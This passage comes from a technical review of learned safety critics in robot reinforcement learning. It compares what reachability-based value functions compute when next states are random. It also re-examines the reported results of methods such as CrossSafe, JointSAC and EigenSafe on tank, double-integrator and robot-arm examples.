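| **V ≥ 0** | Fails (1) | Fails (6) | Fails (6) | Implies with known bounds (1) | Fails (5) | – |

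## What published safety critics compute, and what tests on noisy systems found

An engineer has to know which quantity a critic computes to use these guarantees. V_out and V_in are equal in a deterministic system, so a paper that derives its equation for such a system need not distinguish them. They can differ on random data, and the engineer can then tell from the training target which one the critic approaches.

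### Reading the quantity off the training target

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, train a single safety critic for several two-armed robots. The margin is the distance between an obstacle and the robot or anything it is holding. The critic gives each action a in state s a score Q(s, a), and training reduces the average squared difference between that score and the target

y = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{l(s), max Q(s', a')},

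where s' is the next state in the recorded data and the maximum is over next actions a'. For any score q,

E[(q − y)²] = (q − E[y])² + Var(y),

which is smallest at q = E[y]. Like other learners that use sampled next states, the critic therefore approaches V_out, here with the best next action in place of a fixed policy.

Tabbara and colleagues write their dynamics as deterministic, so the distinction would be irrelevant if their critic received the full state. But its input is only a compressed description of the camera images and the robot's joints. If two situations have the same description but different next states, the outcome is effectively random given that input, and training averages over the possible outcomes.

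The table applies the same reasoning to methods from earlier sections. For each method, the last column gives a system that is likely to fail even though the method, solved exactly, would accept its starting state.

| Method | Quantity when next states are random | Likely failure that it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues; Tabbara and colleagues | V_out | System 5 |
| Rao and colleagues | V_in, with an adversary added | System 4 |
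| *λ-Reachability* | A value between U and G | System 1 |
| Ganai, Gong and colleagues; Li, Tang and Azizan | S, or 1 − S | System 6 with the gate at step 300, if the test is S ≥ 95% and γ is 0.99 |
| Castellano and colleagues | The sign of R | None |

Some critics, such as those of Nakamura and colleagues, are trained inside a world model, a network that predicts how a compressed description of the scene will change. If the model draws the next description at random, a critic trained on those draws approaches V_out for the model's own randomness. If the model was instead trained to output a single prediction that minimises squared error, that prediction tends towards the average of the possible next states.

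In System 4, the average is a tank with 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 cubic metres free, which never occurs. The critic would compare the value of this tank with the present margin of 1 and could again output 1, the same as V_in. The model no longer includes the overflow, so even the worst-case margin would be positive, and a better critic could not correct the error. Jang and colleagues make the related criticism that reachability critics for learned latent dynamics assume a deterministic system and do not account for the randomness of the learned model.

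### A safety theorem and the assumption behind it

Rao and colleagues divide uncertainty into two parts. An adversary chooses a disturbance after seeing the controller's action, and the next state is then drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the action and the disturbance. For fixed policies, the safety value is still V_in. Rao and colleagues describe the states where this value is at least zero as the policy's safe set in the limit as γ approaches 1.

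System 4 is a counterexample to this description. Its V_in is 1 for every γ, so the starting state belongs to the "safe set" however close γ is to 1, yet the tank overflows 60 percent of the time. An adversary would have no choices to make in System 4, so adding one has no effect.

The paper's safety theorem also relies on the robustly safe region, the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever against every disturbance. An action preserves the region if the next state is inside it under every disturbance. Suppose a joint value, which combines task reward with safety, is zero or more for every preserving action. Suppose also that for every other action it is clearly negative under a disturbance that could take the system out of the region. Under the theorem, learning then keeps these signs correct and corrects small departures from them. A controller that picks the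 action with the highest joint value never leaves the region.

However, the proof also assumes that, for some fixed σ > 0, the safety critic itself gives a value of at most −σ to every action with some chance of leaving the region.

If the controller in System 4 has a second action that shuts the inlet and permanently keeps 1 cubic metre free, the starting state is in the robustly safe region, because shutting the inlet can never fail. Leaving the inlet open has a 60 percent chance of leading out of the region, so the assumption requires that action to have a negative safety value. Its safety value is instead 1, the V_in of System 4, so no σ above zero satisfies the assumption. Multiplying all margins by a scale factor K doesn't help, because it only changes the value from 1 to K. The assumption is even harder to meet when failures are rare, because the average next value is negative only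 when the failure probability is above the threshold M/(M + d).

### What the joint value does in the same tank

The theorem's failure to apply does not mean that the learned policy must be unsafe, so it is worth solving the joint equation too. For an action with reward r, it is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{r, l(s)} + γ min{r + E[best next Q], safety value of a}.

In effect, the safety value puts a cap on the ordinary task value. Suppose leaving the inlet open earns a reward of 1 at this step and, if the pump is in time, at every later step. A shut tank earns nothing. Let p be the chance of overflow, and let K be at least 2.2, so that the cap does not affect the drained tank. With γ = 0.9:

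- The shut tank has a joint value of 0, and so does the action of shutting it.
- The drained tank has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.
- The overflowing tank has a value of −K.
- Leaving the inlet open has a value of 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 + 10(1 − p) − pK) = 10 − 0.9p(10 + K), unless the cap lowers it, which does not change its sign.

The controller leaves the inlet open when this last value is positive, which happens when

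p < 11.1/(10 + K).

This is another hidden chance constraint. With p = 0.6, the controller accepts the gamble if K is below about 8.5 and shuts the inlet if K is higher. With K = 1,000, it accepts any chance of overflow below 1.1 percent, even though a risk-free action is available. For a tank with a known p, a large enough K leads to the safe choice, so the advice of Rao and colleagues to set K as high as is practical would help here. The safety critic still rates the gamble as safe, but a large K works because an overflow lowers the joint value by K, while the benefit of a drained tank is limited to the task reward of 10.

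The theorem is more informative if the designer lets the adversary choose when the storm comes. Leaving the inlet open then has a safety value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, as the assumption requires. When the action and the disturbance together determine the next state, there is no average over next states, and the assumption can hold if γ is high enough to catch late failures like System 6's. In that setting, the result is a worst-case guarantee, but it does not show that states with a nonnegative V_in are safe when next states are random.

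The convergence proof also assumes that sampled training targets are correct on average for the V_in equation. Targets computed from a single sampled next state instead average to the right-hand side of the V_out equation. In System 4 with γ = 0.9, the average target is −0.08 when it should be 1. Averaging two sampled next states before taking the minimum raises it only to 0.352. A learner that uses one sample at a time would therefore reject System 4, although the critic described in the theory accepts it.

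### Near-zero violations in simulation

Rao and colleagues tested a neural-network version of their method, called JointSAC, in 11 simulated environments, most with a walking or running robot. An adversary tried to make the robot violate its safety limits or stop making progress. For each environment, they trained five policies and ran each one 300 times.

JointSAC's highest average safety cost in any environment was 0.03 per run, on a one-legged hopping robot. In seven of the 11 environments, its average rounded to zero. Three standard methods that limit expected total cost did worse overall, with averages as high as 152.87. A separate safety filter had lower costs than JointSAC on the hopping robot but earned about a third of the reward. On two versions of a walking task, the filter's average costs were 0.35 and 0.21, while JointSAC's were 0.01 and 0.02.

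If each violation adds 1 to the cost, an average cost of 0.03 means that at most 3 percent of runs contained a violation, because every such run has a cost of at least 1. The trained policies may differ, though. The reported standard deviation across the five policies is 0.08, which is about as large as it can be for five nonnegative numbers with an average of 0.03. Nearly all of the cost must therefore have come from one policy, with an average of about 0.17 per run. A deployed robot uses only one policy, so its average cost could be well above 0.03.

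These results support the method as a whole but are not evidence about V_in. The main uncertainty is the adversary, which the equation treats as a worst case. Jang and colleagues describe the half-cheetah, one of the standard running robots, as a deterministic environment, where V_in and V_out coincide. The competing methods also differ from JointSAC in both their learning algorithms and their safety measures. Rao and colleagues removed learning error by solving their equation exactly for a small system with position and speed, but that system was also deterministic.

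### A critic based on how fast safety decays

Jang and colleagues object to lifetime safety probability, the probability of never failing, because it cannot rank states if noise makes eventual failure certain. It is then zero in every state, as System 7 illustrates. Their method, EigenSafe, measures how quickly the probability of remaining safe falls.

Let P_t(s) be the probability of staying safe for t steps from state s. It satisfies P_{t+1}(s) = E[P_t(s')], with a value of zero in every failure state. This equation is linear, so for large t its solution usually takes the form

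P_t(s) ≈ c φ(s) μᵗ.

The dominant eigenvalue μ is the factor by which the chance of survival shrinks at each step. The function φ shows how safe each state is relative to the others, and c is a constant. In System 7, μ is 0.995. Systems 1 and 2 have a safe outcome that lasts forever, so μ is 1. If φ is set to 1 for that outcome, its values at their starting states are their safety probabilities, 0.2 and 0.999.

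An engineer needs both numbers. In System 7, for example, the only working state has φ = 1 whatever the hazard, so a filter that compares φ with a fixed threshold would never intervene.

### The noisy double integrator

The first version of the EigenSafe paper (Jang and colleagues, 2025) compares this critic with the discounted critic of Fisac and colleagues. The test system was a double integrator, a point on a line whose controller sets its acceleration. Position and speed both had to stay between −1 and 1. Every 0.05 seconds, the controller chose an acceleration between −0.5 and 0.5, and Gaussian noise disturbed the motion. For the discounted critic, the margin was 1 minus the larger of the absolute position and the absolute speed, and the discount factor γ was 0.99. Both critics used uniformly sampled data and networks of the same size.

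Without noise, EigenSafe and the discounted critic found similar safe regions. With noise, EigenSafe still ranked states by relative safety, but the discounted critic ended with an empty safe set. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the critic's failure to converge, and report that it would not converge at all with γ above 0.99.

But an empty set may be the right answer. The noise typically changes the speed by 0.22 per step, about nine times the largest change the controller can make. EigenSafe's learned eigenvalue was 0.9652, so the chance of survival falls by about 3.5 percent per step, and a typical run lasts about 29 steps, or 1.4 seconds. The Gaussian noise makes eventual failure certain, so U is negative in every state.

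Discounting could make some values positive, as it does in System 7. At γ = 0.99, however, the average episode lasts 99 further steps, more than three times as long as the system usually survives. If the survival chance fell by 3.5 percent at every step from the start, S would be only about 0.22. An exact solution of the V_out equation would show whether any state should have a positive value, and a grid could provide one because the system has only two dimensions. The comparison relies on plots of the learned functions, without measured failure frequencies, so readers cannot tell whether a negative value is correct or the result of bad training.

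EigenSafe also had learning errors. Without noise, its learned eigenvalue was 1.0042, although no survival factor can exceed 1. An error of this size matters most for fairly safe systems. It would raise System 7's eigenvalue from 0.995 to 0.9992, and the estimated average time to failure from 200 steps to 1,250.

### EigenSafe's later tests

The version that Jang and colleagues published at Robotics: Science and Systems in 2026 no longer includes the double integrator. It compares complete learning methods on four simulated tasks, such as keeping a ball on a plate carried by a walking robot. EigenSafe balanced reward and time to first failure better than three other methods. But one of those, by Ganai, Gong and colleagues, also learns a failure probability, so that comparison does not test a probability against a margin. Another ignored safety. Each result comes from at most 60 episodes,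 and even 60 runs without a failure would show only that the failure probability is below about 5 percent.

Jang and colleagues came closer to checking a critic against observed failures in an experiment with a real robot arm. The arm had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without spilling any or hitting anything. At each step, a policy trained on human demonstrations proposed 50 actions, and the robot took the one with the k-th highest safety score. They ran 20 trials for each of several values of k. Choosing higher-scoring actions generally led to fewer failures, but the best results came at k = 10.

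The exception was k = 1, where the robot always took the highest-scoring action. This worked less well, which Jang and colleagues attributed to actions unlike any in the training data. That is a learning error, since a correct score would not become less reliable at the top of the ranking. The score also came from recordings of 150 successes and 203 failures, so it measured how safe an action was if the robot then behaved as it had in those recordings, rather than under the policy it actually followed.

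### Collision rates and the effect of the discount

Tabbara and colleagues tested their critic as a filter for simulated robot arms. A planner without information about an obstacle proposed each action, and the filter switched to a learned safe policy whenever the action's value was negative. Without the filter, 64.1 percent of episodes contained a collision. With it, the rate was 39.8 percent for robots seen in training and 49.8 percent for a robot left out of training. The share of completed tasks fell from 32.2 percent to 23.7 percent for the robots seen in training and 29.4 percent for the one left out. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that collision rates remain relatively high and that the filter has no formal guarantee.

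The discount may explain some of the remaining collisions. They used γ = 0.9 with 25 control steps per second, so the average episode in the discounted equation lasts only nine further steps, or 0.36 seconds. Suppose an arm is certain to hit an obstacle, and its margin falls from M by the same amount v at each step. If the lowest margin comes after n steps, the value is

M − 9v(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

This is positive whenever M is at least 9v, that is, when contact is nine or more steps away. Even a perfectly trained critic would therefore approve this arm's actions until less than 0.36 seconds before the collision.

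Other results suggest learning error, because collision rates varied while the safety equation and γ stayed the same. With a different pretrained image encoder and a simpler description of the robot, the collision rate for robots seen in training was 50.4 percent instead of 39.8 percent. The filter reduced collisions from 66.4 to 13.3 percent for one of those robots, but only from 61.2 to 56.9 percent for another. The collision rate counted only physical contact, whereas the margin measured overlap between simplified shapes, which can occur without contact. An error in the shapes could therefore be mistaken for an error in the critic.

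### A comparison on identical data

An earlier experiment controlled the training data more carefully. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) trained a margin critic and a critic of expected total cost on the same samples from two standard problems, a double integrator and a simple car that steers. Both problems have an exact mathematical solution for the set of safe states. The expected-cost critic did reasonably well on the double integrator but not on the car. The margin critic was almost perfect on both and varied little between training runs.

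The experiment measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe state scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged, even if every unsafe state then had a positive score. A near-perfect AUROC therefore does not show that zero is the right threshold. The experiment does show that the margin equation was easier to learn from those samples. But because it classified each state only as safe or unsafe, it cannot show how an average margin relates to a failure probability of 1, 20 or 60 percent.
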